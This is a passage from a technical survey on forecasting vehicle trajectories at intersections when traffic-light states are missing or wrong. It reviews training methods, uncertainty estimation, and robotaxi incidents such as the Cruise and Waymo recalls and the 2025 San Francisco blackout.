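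When a traffic signal is overridden, the estimate of its state can be wrong about the lamp but still useful for forecasting. Campbell gives the example of a police officer directing traffic at a broken light, where the movement of other vehicles shows whom the officer is letting through. An estimate of "green" then means only that a stream of traffic is free to go. It means the same if the lamp still works and shows red, but a model that also uses the camera will combine the red reading with the evidence from traffic and may produce the wrong forecast. The usual colour sequence doesn't apply either, since an officer can stop one stream and start another at any moment.

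## Training predictors for missing inputs and making them report doubt

Developers can prepare a predictor for missing inputs in four ways. They can hide the inputs during part of its training, teach it to imitate a better-informed network, have it estimate them before it forecasts, or send it the missing information over a second channel. When the visible traffic doesn't reveal a light's colour, only a second channel can supply it. The other three methods can at best assign the right probabilities to stopping and going. A planner that relies on those probabilities also needs a warning when the model isn't fit to forecast the scene.

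### Hiding inputs during training

Input dropout needs no change to the network beyond a code for "missing". For traffic lights, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of recorded scenes with known signal states.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each scene. If it is below the chosen dropout rate, replace the states of the lights with the code for "unknown".
3. Run the predictor on the altered scenes.
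4. Compare the forecasts with the paths that the vehicles really took, which stay the same.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the error.

Each round uses new random numbers, so the same scene appears sometimes with the light and sometimes without it.

*Context-Informed Ship Trajectory Prediction via Conditional Attention* (2026) applies the method to a ship predictor with two additional inputs, context and metadata. Training multiplies each input by a random switch:

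$$W'=b_W\,W,\qquad a'=b_a\,a$$

Here $W$ is the context, $a$ is the metadata, and each switch $b$ is 0 with a set probability and 1 otherwise. In practice, the software draws the switches once per batch and omits dropped inputs. The model sums its inputs' contributions, so a missing input adds nothing and cannot be mistaken for a real value of zero.

If a developer hides inputs independently during training, inputs that usually disappear together will be missing together too rarely. For example, a vehicle that loses its map usually loses traffic-signal information too, but if the map and the signals were each hidden independently in 30% of batches, the signals would be missing in only 30% of the batches without a map.

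The drop rate can also vary. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021), which introduced the PRIME predictor, drops points from vehicles' past tracks at a rate drawn at random between 0 and 0.6 for each sequence. The software fills each dropped point with the nearest remaining position and flags it as filled in. It always keeps the last position, because a vehicle must be detected to be a target.

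*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) describes a more selective procedure for training a robot controller. Each training step measures how much the controller's attention draws on each input, and inputs are blanked whole, one at a time. The dropout rate starts at zero, rises to a maximum partway through training and returns to zero. Ending with complete inputs may protect accuracy when nothing is missing, but it seems risky when a traffic light is hidden. The last stage of training no longer corrects forecasts made with blanked inputs, so their probabilities may drift.

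Dropout can be very effective when the missing input is the kind it removed during training. When Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues deleted the road from their two predictors' input, dropout recovered between half and nearly nine tenths of the lost accuracy, though it made one predictor 16% less accurate when the map was present.

Training with simulated gaps directly constrains a predictor's forecasts only for the gaps that were simulated. At a junction with eight movements, each light can be visible or hidden, which makes 256 patterns. If a developer always hides either all the lights or none, the network trains on only two of these. It may handle the other 254 well, but the training does not guarantee it. Similarly, deleting the whole map during training does not prepare a predictor for a map that lacks one lane, the fault that raised PRIME's errors severalfold.

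Blanking also doesn't help with inputs that are present but wrong, since a misread light still has a valid colour and no flag. It may even worsen forecasts at dark signals, because the drivers in a blanked recording were obeying a working light. The network may then assign almost no probability to a driver stopping briefly and then going.

### Imitating a network with a better map

In distillation, a network with good inputs (the teacher) guides the training of a network with poorer ones (the student). Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Navigation Maps for Learning-Based Motion Prediction*, used distillation to improve predictions made with OpenStreetMap. They first trained a teacher with an HD map, then used it to guide a student of the same design that received only the positions of roads, without lanes.

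Both networks have a stage at which they combine the target vehicle and the map into one list of numbers, called an embedding. While training the student, the researchers added a penalty for differing from the teacher at this stage:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{model}}+\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\xi'_i-\xi_i)^2$$

Here $\xi'$ is the teacher's embedding, $\xi$ is the student's, $d$ is the length of the teacher's embedding, and $L_{\text{model}}$ is the ordinary forecasting loss. They also tried a student embedding 1.5 times as long as the teacher's, so that a third of its values had no counterpart in the teacher's embedding and could describe features of the coarse map.

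The table gives the minFDE in metres for three-second forecasts with six paths, on about 39,000 sequences from Argoverse 1.

| Map and training | LaneGCN | HiVT |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| OpenStreetMap | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| OpenStreetMap, longer embedding | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| OpenStreetMap, teacher | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| OpenStreetMap, teacher, longer embedding | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| HD map | 1.08 | 1.03 |

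For LaneGCN, the coarse map alone closed 0.07 metres of the 0.20-metre gap between no map and an HD map, and distillation from the teacher closed another 0.04. For HiVT, most of the improvement over the plain OpenStreetMap version came from the longer embedding. Distillation improved the result by only another 0.02 metres, which could be chance variation between training runs. When HiVT's embedding held only the teacher's values, distillation did not help.

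Almost all the extra work is in training. Developers have to train two networks and need an HD map of the places in their recordings, but the finished student runs without the teacher network or the map. This suits a company that has mapped a few districts and wants to drive beyond them. Schmidt and colleagues reviewed more than 400 sequences by eye and found only two clear failures. In one, the student missed a turn into a road that branched off at a sharp angle.

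Argoverse 1 has no signal states, so this experiment could not test whether distillation also helps with a missing light. There is a limit to what it could do. A student without the light cannot copy an embedding that depends on the colour, and the squared penalty is smallest when it produces the average over the colours:

$$\xi(X)=\sum_s p(s\mid X)\,\xi'(X,s)$$

The average depends on the probability of each colour given the visible traffic, so the penalty might encourage the student to use the movement of surrounding vehicles as evidence about the light. But the rest of the network would still have to turn the blended embedding into two separate futures, which it can learn to do only if the forecasting loss rewards it.

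### Filling in the gap first

In *RMP-YOLO*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) built a predictor that reconstructs the missing part of a vehicle's past track before forecasting its future. They argue that public datasets make this step look unnecessary. Every target vehicle in Argoverse 1 and 2 has a complete track, and Waymo's targets have 97% of theirs on average, whereas in real driving a vehicle may have been in view for only a tenth of a second.

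One attention layer gathers information from the nearest road users and pieces of map, and a small network then reconstructs the track by outputting a position and velocity for every past time step. The predictor adds the rebuilt track to what it already had and continues as usual. In training, the researchers hide 70% of the input at random and add the average absolute difference between the rebuilt and true tracks to the loss.

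On complete tracks, adding the module and the masking changed accuracy only slightly. In tests with a fifth of the training data, minADE rose from 0.631 to 0.636 metres, while the miss rate fell from 14.7% to 14.5%. The module added about 1 millisecond to MTR's running time of 80 milliseconds, but 13 milliseconds to SIMPL's 49.

On incomplete tracks, Sun and colleagues' method consistently lowered the errors of the existing predictors HiVT and SIMPL, and accuracy fell more slowly as more of the track went missing. They attribute this to the reconstruction. Some of the improvement may come from the masking alone, which is a form of input dropout, but their ablation did not test masking without reconstruction.

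A missing traffic light can be handled in the same order as a missing position, by first estimating it from nearby vehicles and then forecasting, but the training loss has to change. A missing position between two known ones can vary only a little, so a single best guess is nearly right. With a hidden light, the same loss would favour filling in the likelier colour, and the forecast would leave out the other. A signal module should instead output a probability for each colour, train with a loss that rewards correct probabilities, and pass all of the probabilities to the forecasting step. It also needs true colours to learn from, so developers would have to hide lights whose state they know.

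Two related methods pass on uncertainty about an input in this way. *ModalPatch* (2026), which deals with detecting objects when a sensor drops out, predicts the missing sensor's data from earlier moments and gives less weight to uncertain predictions. With half of the data missing, prediction raised the detection score (mAP) of two detectors by 6.6 and 13.2 percentage points, and the weighting added another 4.3 and 3.8. In *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024), the predictor DenseTNT received a map drawn from sensor data and forecast a path that crossed the left edge of the road. When the map also included how certain each line was, the forecasts stayed inside that edge, which was one of the more certain lines.

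### A second source for the signal

Roadside equipment can read the light's state from the signal hardware and send it by radio, as in the Ann Arbor study. In the recordings used in *V2X-RECT* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), such a feed gives each light's colour, the lane it controls and the time left before it changes, ten times a second. Ordinary camera readings don't include the time left, although a light about to change causes some of the largest forecasting errors.

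In *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything*, a computer at the junction runs the I2XTraj model, which uses the lights' colours and remaining times to predict the paths of all vehicles there, sometimes well over a hundred. The computer broadcasts these forecasts instead of the signal states. Vehicles with any kind of driving system can use them without sending anything back.

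The model was trained and tested on recordings from 28 Chinese junctions, using five seconds of past motion to forecast the next five. Signals mattered about as much as the map on this data, unlike on Waymo's. The model's minADE for a single target rose from 0.76 to 0.78 metres without its signal component, and to 0.79 metres without the map.

A broadcast forecast arrives late because it takes 112 milliseconds to compute and more time to transmit. The table shows how delay affected forecasts for a single target.

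| Delay (ms) | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 1.49 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 1.50 | 23% |
| 200 | 0.97 | 1.48 | 23% |
| 300 | 1.15 | 1.49 | 24% |
| 400 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 26% |
| 500 | 1.87 | 1.73 | 30% |

The paper describes the forecasts as reliable at delays of up to 400 milliseconds. That is fair for the endpoint, where the error barely changes, but the average error at that delay is 79% higher than with no delay. The added error must therefore be mostly in the earlier part of the forecast. A vehicle could use its own predictor for about the first second, which current motion largely determines, and the broadcast for the rest.

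In a separate test, randomly discarding half of the past observations raised minADE to 0.91 metres. Neither test cut off the signal feed itself.

A second source helps most when it fails independently of the first. If the camera misses the light 5% of the time and the radio link is down 2% of the time, independent failures would overlap 0.1% of the time. But a power cut can shut off both the traffic lights and the roadside computer, unless the computer has a battery. Most junctions also lack this equipment, so a predictor must still work without it.

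### Doubt about the colour and doubt about the model

A predictor may give even odds that a vehicle will stop or go for two different reasons. It may have learned from many similar scenes that drivers there stop half the time, because the light is red half the time. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and a clear view of the light would remove it. Or the scene may be unlike anything in the training data, and the even split is an accident. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce.

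A deep ensemble can separate them. It consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting values. With $K$ networks, each giving a forecast $p_k$, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)+D$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero when the forecast is certain and 0.69 for an even choice between two futures, and $D$ measures how much the networks disagree. If five networks all give stopping a 50% probability, the total entropy is 0.69 and $D$ is zero, so the doubt is about the signal's colour. If they give 95%, 95%, 50%, 5% and 5%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.69, but the average entropy of the individual networks is only 0.30 and $D$ is 0.40 (allowing for rounding).

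An ensemble is a good check for missing inputs that training did not cover. Networks trained without missing signal states may well make different predictions when they encounter one, while networks trained with input dropout should give similar probabilities of stopping and going. The check fails when the networks share a mistake. For example, if they all encode "green" and "unknown" the same way, they may all predict that a car will drive on when the signal state is missing.

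### What an ensemble detected at real junctions

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, trained five copies of a predictor called GRIP++ on drone recordings of the junction in Tianjin. Each copy outputs a single path for the next three seconds. The average of the five is the forecast, and their spread gives the doubt score. For the endpoint, the score is

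$$\ln 2\pi+1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\sigma_x^2\,\sigma_y^2)$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the spreads in the two directions.

Averaging the networks' forecasts also reduced the average error slightly, to 0.389 metres, compared with 0.402–0.408 metres for the individual networks. However, it requires training, storing and running five networks. A method that needs only one network, run several times with parts of it randomly switched off, gave worse doubt scores and raised the error to 0.477 metres.

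Shao and colleagues tested single networks trained at other junctions on the Tianjin recordings. Their errors were 1.9 to 3.7 times as large as those of a network trained on Tianjin data, and the ensembles' doubt scores were higher where errors were larger.

They also looked at which features of a scene are associated with large errors. The number of road users within 10 to 50 metres, their density and their potential conflicts with the target correlated only weakly with the error and the doubt score (rank correlations between −0.2 and 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1). The target's own speed and acceleration mattered much more, especially its acceleration during the forecast. A second analysis, which can also detect more complicated relationships, led to the same conclusions.

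Surrounding traffic may still contain useful information, because these features measure how crowded and conflicted a scene is, not which way the traffic is moving or what that implies about the light. A long queue can make a forecast easier because the vehicles in it can't move. The result does mean that a busy scene alone is a poor warning that a forecast will be wrong. This predictor fails when vehicles suddenly change speed, and traffic lights cause many of those changes.

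Doubt was also higher for drivers who ran red or yellow lights. A planner would want warning of such drivers, but the ensemble may only have been reacting to speed. Current speed predicted its doubt score best, and many drivers who obey a red light are standing still. Comparing violators with drivers who cross on green at the same speed would show whether the score reflects anything besides speed.

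This ensemble also cannot separate the two kinds of doubt, because each network outputs a single path with no probabilities. When the light is hidden, all five might predict the same compromise between stopping and going, and the score would stay low even though the vehicle could do either. They might instead predict different futures, and the score would then count doubt about the colour as doubt about the model. Shao and colleagues leave separating the two to later work.

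### SHIFT and traffic rules

SHIFT, which Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, introduced, estimates both kinds of doubt with one network. It chooses among 415 fixed paths and gives each a probability. One part of its output layer estimates how unpredictable the drivers are in the given scene. Another part compares the scene with the training data, using

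$$\kappa(h,h')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the network's internal descriptions of two scenes and $\sigma$ sets the scale. If $\kappa$ is close to zero for every training scene, the data say little about the new one and the model's own uncertainty stays high. All this takes 7.4 milliseconds per forecast, compared with 5.6 for the basic network.

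SHIFT also learns traffic rules before it learns from recorded driving. The rules cover staying on the road, stopping at red lights, giving way at signs and yielding to pedestrians. A language model turns the written rules into short programs, which people check, and the programs mark which of the 415 paths each rule allows in a scene. The network trains on these marks first. It then trains on recorded driving, with a penalty for moving far from the weights learned from the rules. The rules act as a prior, a starting assumption that enough evidence can override.

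The rules helped only slightly. The table shows the error of the most likely path over six seconds on nuScenes, and the negative log-likelihood. Lower is better for both.

| Version | minADE, top path (m) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 4.15 | 3.15 |
| Stopping and giving way only | 4.10 | 3.17 |
| Staying on the road only | 4.25 | 3.20 |
| No rules | 4.22 | 3.19 |
| No rules, no separate estimate of driver unpredictability | 4.53 | 3.23 |

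All the rules together reduced the error by 0.07 metres, or under 2%, while the full model's results varied by about 0.04 metres between training runs. Estimating driver unpredictability separately reduced the error by 0.31 metres. Rules should help more when training data are scarce, and in the simpler model without that estimate, they reduced the error by 0.22 metres with all the data and 0.31 metres with a tenth of it.

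The red-light rule in particular could teach the network at most that cars tend to stop at certain lines, because nuScenes does not record the colours of its traffic lights and the network's input image shows stop lines but no signal states. Manas and colleagues acknowledge that a model learns nothing useful from a rule if the input lacks what the rule refers to.

In this setting, every signal is effectively hidden. Uncertainty about a signal's colour should therefore appear as driver unpredictability, while the comparison with training scenes should respond to unfamiliar roads or layouts. Manas and colleagues tested SHIFT in a city it had not been trained on. Its top-path error in Boston was 4.97 metres after training in Singapore, compared with 4.27 metres after training in Boston. They report accuracy and the quality of the probabilities, but not whether the model's estimated uncertainty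 rose in the unfamiliar city.

### Checking the model against the recent past

A predictor can also be tested on motion that has already happened. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) adds a small decoder to a trained predictor and teaches the decoder to forecast the second half of each observed track from the first half. On the road, the true second half has already been observed, so the software can compute the decoder's error immediately. It then calculates how strongly that error would change the decoder's last layer if training continued, and a large value signals that the data have shifted. The original predictor does not change, so its accuracy does not suffer.

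This method detects unusual motion, and a missing light does not make motion unusual. A car approaching a hidden signal at a steady 12 m/s has an ordinary past, so the decoder should forecast it well. At a dark signal, the score might rise once cars start stopping and taking turns, but that is too late to flag the first car.

| Method | Doubt about the colour | Doubt about whether the model applies |
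|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from one network trained with input dropout | Yes, if the probabilities are accurate | No |
| Ensemble with one path per network (Shao and colleagues) | Only mixed with doubt about the model | Yes, unless all the networks share the mistake |
| SHIFT (Manas and colleagues) | Yes, as driver unpredictability | In principle, for scenes far from the training data |
| Forecasting the past (De Vita and colleagues) | No | Yes, if recent motion is unusual |

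None of these methods identifies a signal as unlit. If an unlit signal has the same "unknown" code as a signal whose colour was not observed, an ensemble or SHIFT may show only ordinary uncertainty about its colour. A separate code for unlit signals would therefore help more than a better uncertainty score.

### Adapting while driving

Test-time adaptation changes a network's weights during use, when the data no longer match its training. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies this to networks that drive from raw sensor data. Because the right answers are unavailable during use, a common method in image recognition adjusts the network to make its outputs more confident. This would be harmful when a traffic light is hidden, because the correct forecast may be an even split between possible futures, and the adjustment would push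 it towards one of them without new evidence.

A trajectory predictor could learn from its recent errors, since each vehicle's actual path can be observed a few seconds after the forecast. It could learn, for instance, that drivers in a new city brake later than those in its training data. These updates would have to be slow compared with the traffic-light cycle. If the network adapted during a single long red phase, it could learn that cars at this junction always stop, and it would then forecast a stop for the first car to arrive on green.

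## What missing signal information does to safety at intersections

A wrong forecast leads to a collision only if the planner acts on it and nobody corrects the mistake in time. Forecasts have caused robotaxis to brake or start moving when they shouldn't have, and robotaxis have also had trouble at signals that were dark or overridden. But none of the accounts discussed below traces a collision to a forecast made without the signal state.

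### How a forecast error becomes a collision

Suppose a self-driving vehicle is waiting at its stop line to turn left. An oncoming car with a green light is 40 metres from its own stop line and travelling at 12 m/s. The predictor wrongly predicts that the car will brake for a red light, perhaps because the software has misclassified an ordinary green as a protected left-turn arrow, which would mean that oncoming traffic has a red light. The planner starts the turn while the oncoming car continues at the same speed.

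At 12 m/s, the car covers the 40 metres to its stop line in $40/12=3.3$ seconds. If the two paths cross 10 metres beyond the line, it reaches the crossing point after 4.2 seconds. Suppose the self-driving vehicle has to drive 12 metres to reach the oncoming lane and 20 metres to clear it. Accelerating from rest at 2 m/s², it covers $t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds, so it enters the lane after 3.5 seconds and leaves it after 4.5. The car arrives while the self-driving vehicle is still in the lane and hits the back of it.

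There is time to prevent this, because the predictor makes a new forecast several times a second. The self-driving vehicle can stop short of the oncoming lane by braking at 4 m/s², provided it starts braking within about 2.8 seconds of setting off. After two seconds, the oncoming car is still travelling at 12 m/s, whereas steady braking for the line would have slowed it to 8.4 m/s. It is now 16 metres from the line and could stop there only by braking at 4.5 m/s², which few drivers would plan to do. A predictor that uses this evidence properly should have dropped the braking forecast by then, which leaves the planner 0.8 seconds to react.

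A missing signal state may therefore be less dangerous than a wrong one. When the state is missing, the predictor relies mainly on the car's motion, which soon shows that the car is not stopping. A false red conflicts with that motion, and because the signal input was nearly always right in training, the predictor may correct its forecast too late.

### The opposite error

If the predictor predicts that another car will drive on and that car brakes instead, the self-driving vehicle waits unnecessarily. The delay may last only a few seconds, until the other car has visibly slowed. But if a left-turn arrow ends during the wait, the self-driving vehicle and everyone queuing behind it lose a full signal cycle.

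A planner can compare the two errors by their expected costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the oncoming car drives on, $q$ the probability that a collision then follows despite late braking, $C$ the cost of a collision and $W$ the cost of a needless wait. Turning is worthwhile only if

$$p\,q\,C<(1-p)\,W,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\frac{W}{qC+W}$$

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a wait, and late braking prevents 99 collisions in 100, the planner should turn only when $p$, the chance that the other car drives on, is below about 1%. A forecast that gives braking a 95% probability leaves $p$ at 5%, which is too high to turn. The forecast must therefore distinguish a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance, and a predictor trained mainly to place one of its six paths close to the recorded one may be unreliable at probabilities this small.

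Stopping halfway through a turn can cause a collision, while waiting at the stop line does little harm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which the robotaxi company Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes one such collision. In June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left in San Francisco while another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard. The other car went straight on and struck the robotaxi's rear right side.

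The crash injured two people (Shepardson, 2022), and Cruise recalled the software in 80 vehicles. The police put most of the blame on the speeding driver. Cruise argued that its software had avoided the worse of two possible collisions. In the filing, it also acknowledged that the software may not have correctly predicted the sudden change of path or reacted to it well enough.

No signal information was missing here, as far as the filing shows. If anything, the lane marking misled the predictor. The car's speed was evidence against an immediate right turn, since a 10-metre-radius turn is comfortable only at about 6 m/s (13 mph), a third of the car's speed. The filing doesn't give the car's distance, so it is unclear whether the driver still had room to slow down.

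### Why recordings do not give a collision risk

Average errors like those in the earlier sections cannot be converted into collision rates, because the effect of a forecast error depends on how the self-driving vehicle moves. In the left-turn example, the forecast is 22.5 metres off after five seconds whatever the self-driving vehicle does. If the vehicle accelerated at 3 m/s² instead of 2, it would clear the lane after 3.7 seconds, half a second before the car arrived. If it were going straight instead of turning, the error would not matter.

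A real driver who sees a vehicle pulling across may brake or swerve, but a car replayed from a recording follows its original path and hits anything in the way. A simulator that replays recorded paths therefore produces too many collisions, while one whose simulated drivers always obey the lights and always brake in time produces too few.

Dangerous errors are also rare. Cruise reported one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. At that rate, a test set with 3,000 left turns would have about a 2% chance of containing a crash. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one crash in 22,000 turns to one in five million.

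Closed-loop tests deal with some of these problems, but those described so far do not measure how missing signal information affects collisions. In the University of Florida simulations, average error ranked two predictors in the wrong order, but both received the signal states throughout. The nuPlan experiment did compare a driving policy with and without signal information, and the policy scored better with it. However, the experiment tested a network that chooses the vehicle's own actions, and the overall score doesn't give the number of collisions.

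Closed-loop tests can also find faults that come from the predictor and the planner together. One such fault reached public roads. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights then drove on too early, because the software had calculated that they were in the way.

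The feature had existed before without causing this behaviour, and the new prediction method might have been harmless without the feature. Comparing forecasts with recordings could have shown an improvement. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. In November 2025 it installed a remedy on all 3,067 affected vehicles that made staying stopped for the bus the system's first priority.

The update may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. No signal was missing here either, since the bus's lights were flashing in front of the vehicles. But the case shows that a change to the predictor can affect when a vehicle moves even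 if the rules it follows stay the same.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune describes videos of Waymo cars that stopped at unlit traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and human drivers had to swerve around them. One resident counted five Waymos at the light outside his apartment. Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, but it is not known how many were on the road. The company paused the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

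According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. Sometimes a car first sends staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and some cars' long waits added to the congestion.

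The figure of 7,000 shows that the rule often worked. It does not give a failure rate because Waymo does not report how many crossings needed a confirmation, how long the cars waited or how many stood in a traffic lane. If 1% of the crossings had gone wrong, about 70 cars would have stalled. Neither Waymo nor Fortune mentions a collision.

#### How a backlog grows

A small rise in the number of questions can stop a large part of a fleet. Suppose 300 robotaxis are on the road, each moving car meets a dark signal every three minutes, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute, taking half a minute for each. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the number of waiting cars grows until the cars still moving send requests only as fast as the staff can answer them. If $N$ is the fleet size, $\mu$ the number of answers per minute and $r$ the number of requests per minute from each moving car,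 the number standing still is

$$L=N-\frac{\mu}{r}$$

whenever demand exceeds capacity.

| Share of dark signals where a car asks | Cars standing | Time each car stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 4 | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 2 | 180 | 9 minutes |

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the delay a standing car causes to the cars behind it. If cars go from making a request at one in ten signals to one in four, there are 2.5 times as many requests but 12 times as many standing cars. During a small outage, the same system would have seemed to work well.

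#### The company's fix

Waymo's main change is to send its cars information about power cuts in the area, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It is also revising the confirmation checks to suit its present size. Waymo does not describe how the software uses the outage information, but Bayes' rule shows why it should help. In the earlier example, an unread light in clear view had a 9% chance of being dark. If the car knows that 90% of the lights in the district have no power, and its software still fails to read one working light in a hundred, the same unread light is dark with a probability of

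$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1\times0.01}\approx 99.9\%$$

It then has much less reason to ask.

Some drivers will not stop at a dark signal, so knowing that the signal is dark is not enough to predict what they will do. Police also directed traffic by hand at some junctions that day, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may be disobeying an officer.

#### The critics' case

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought the company could not support so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

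Waymo's later account of a backlog supports him on the first point, but the operations and software problems were not entirely separate. The staff were overloaded because the software kept sending them requests about a situation it was supposed to handle alone.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, objects that some of the cars appeared to wait in junctions and live traffic lanes. The engineering standard SAE J3016 grades automated driving by level, and a level 4 system has to reach a safe state without a human taking over. Smith argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a state while it waits for help, but arguably at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe state.

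Before Waymo published its account, Smith also speculated about three possible causes. The power cut might have taken down the wireless network, so no help could reach the cars. The assistants might have suggested actions that the cars' own software rejected. Or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account best fits the third explanation, but it does not detail how the queue worked or rule out the other two.

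Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. The order in which staff answer them then matters, because a car at the back cannot use its permission to move until the car in front has moved. A system that treats each car separately could use scarce staff time on cars that are still blocked. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed assistants and involve local officials as well as companies. Waymo has promised to revise its emergency procedures and coordinate with the mayor's office.

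This evidence does not show whether the trajectory predictor was the cause. A car might have requested confirmation because its camera images did not clearly show whether the light was off, because its forecasts of the other drivers were too uncertain, or because its planner found no gap that met its safety margin. Any of these would have left the car stationary with its hazard lights on.

### An officer out of view

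Eleven months later, Waymo recalled its software over how it handles junctions where a person directs traffic. The recall followed a collision. Waymo told Claims Journal that its car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. The company completed the software update on 6 November 2026. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it filed this recall and another, about closed freeway lanes, on 19 November.

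*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and summarises the problem as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. That suggests the officer stopped the car, which then lost sight of the officer and set off. The account in Claims Journal would also fit a car that the officer had waved forward and that was already crossing when the view was blocked. That account omits what the car hit, whether anyone was hurt and what colour the traffic light showed.

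If the first sequence is right, perception may have lost the officer, which is unavoidable when a passing van blocks the view, and the software may then have discarded the instruction too soon. The University of Toronto filter described earlier discards a light's colour after half a second without a detection. A similar rule for hand signals would cancel an order to stop almost at once, and the car would go back to following the traffic light, which might be green.

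The predictor could also have failed in the same few seconds. If the officer was waving the side road through against a red light, a predictor that relied on the traffic signal would have forecast that those cars would stay stopped. The planner would then have had a green light and an apparently empty path. Alternatively, the forecasts may have been right and the planner misjudged the gap, or a remote assistant may have given a wrong answer. The published description doesn't have enough detail to show which explanation is correct, and the update could have addressed any of them.

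A sensible rule would have the car obey an officer's order to stop until the officer cancels it, since obeying for too long only delays the car. Permission to go should lapse if the car loses sight of the officer before entering the junction, because the officer may have changed the instruction. This rule doesn't answer the questions Hogan raises in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, such as what a car should do when the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer.

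The completed update is not yet evidence that the problem is solved. In the companion recall, Waymo had recorded eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and it updated the software on 6 November to reduce them. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones, a situation much like an overridden signal.

Rivers notes that Waymo also says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could well be true, but it may be little evidence of how safely the cars drive when an officer is directing traffic or a blackout has disabled the signals, because those situations make up a tiny part of all driving.

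### What each fallback costs when everyone uses it

A fallback that works well for one car can fail when hundreds of cars use it at once, as is likely during a power cut. If each car switches to a fallback whenever its predictor outputs high uncertainty, a district of dark signals will trigger the switch in every car at about the same time. The accounts above describe or imply four fallbacks.

| Fallback | Cost to one car | Cost when hundreds use it |
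|---|---|---|
| Treat the junction as a four-way stop | A few seconds, plus its turn in the queue | Lower junction capacity, but traffic keeps moving |
| Slow down on approach | A few seconds | Slower streets, with no answer to who goes first |
| Stop and ask a person | The time to get an answer | Waits that grow sharply once requests exceed staff |
| Pull over | The trip, and a wait for collection | Shortage of kerb space, stranded passengers |

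The four-way stop is the only one of these options that gets a car across a junction with failed lights without outside help. California and New York law also requires it of human drivers, so other people can anticipate it. But it slows all traffic. Consider a junction of two roads with one lane in each direction, where 15 cars per lane cross in each 30-second green and every change of lights takes five seconds. It can handle about 3,100 cars an hour. If the lights fail and one car enters every three seconds, it handles 1,200. If one in every ten cars is a robotaxi that hesitates for an extra three seconds, capacity falls by another 9%.

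Following the rule also depends on the predictor, which has to forecast whether the driver on the side road will go in turn, wait or fail to stop. If it was trained only on data from working lights, it has had few examples of this behaviour. A cautious planner may then wait indefinitely for a gap.

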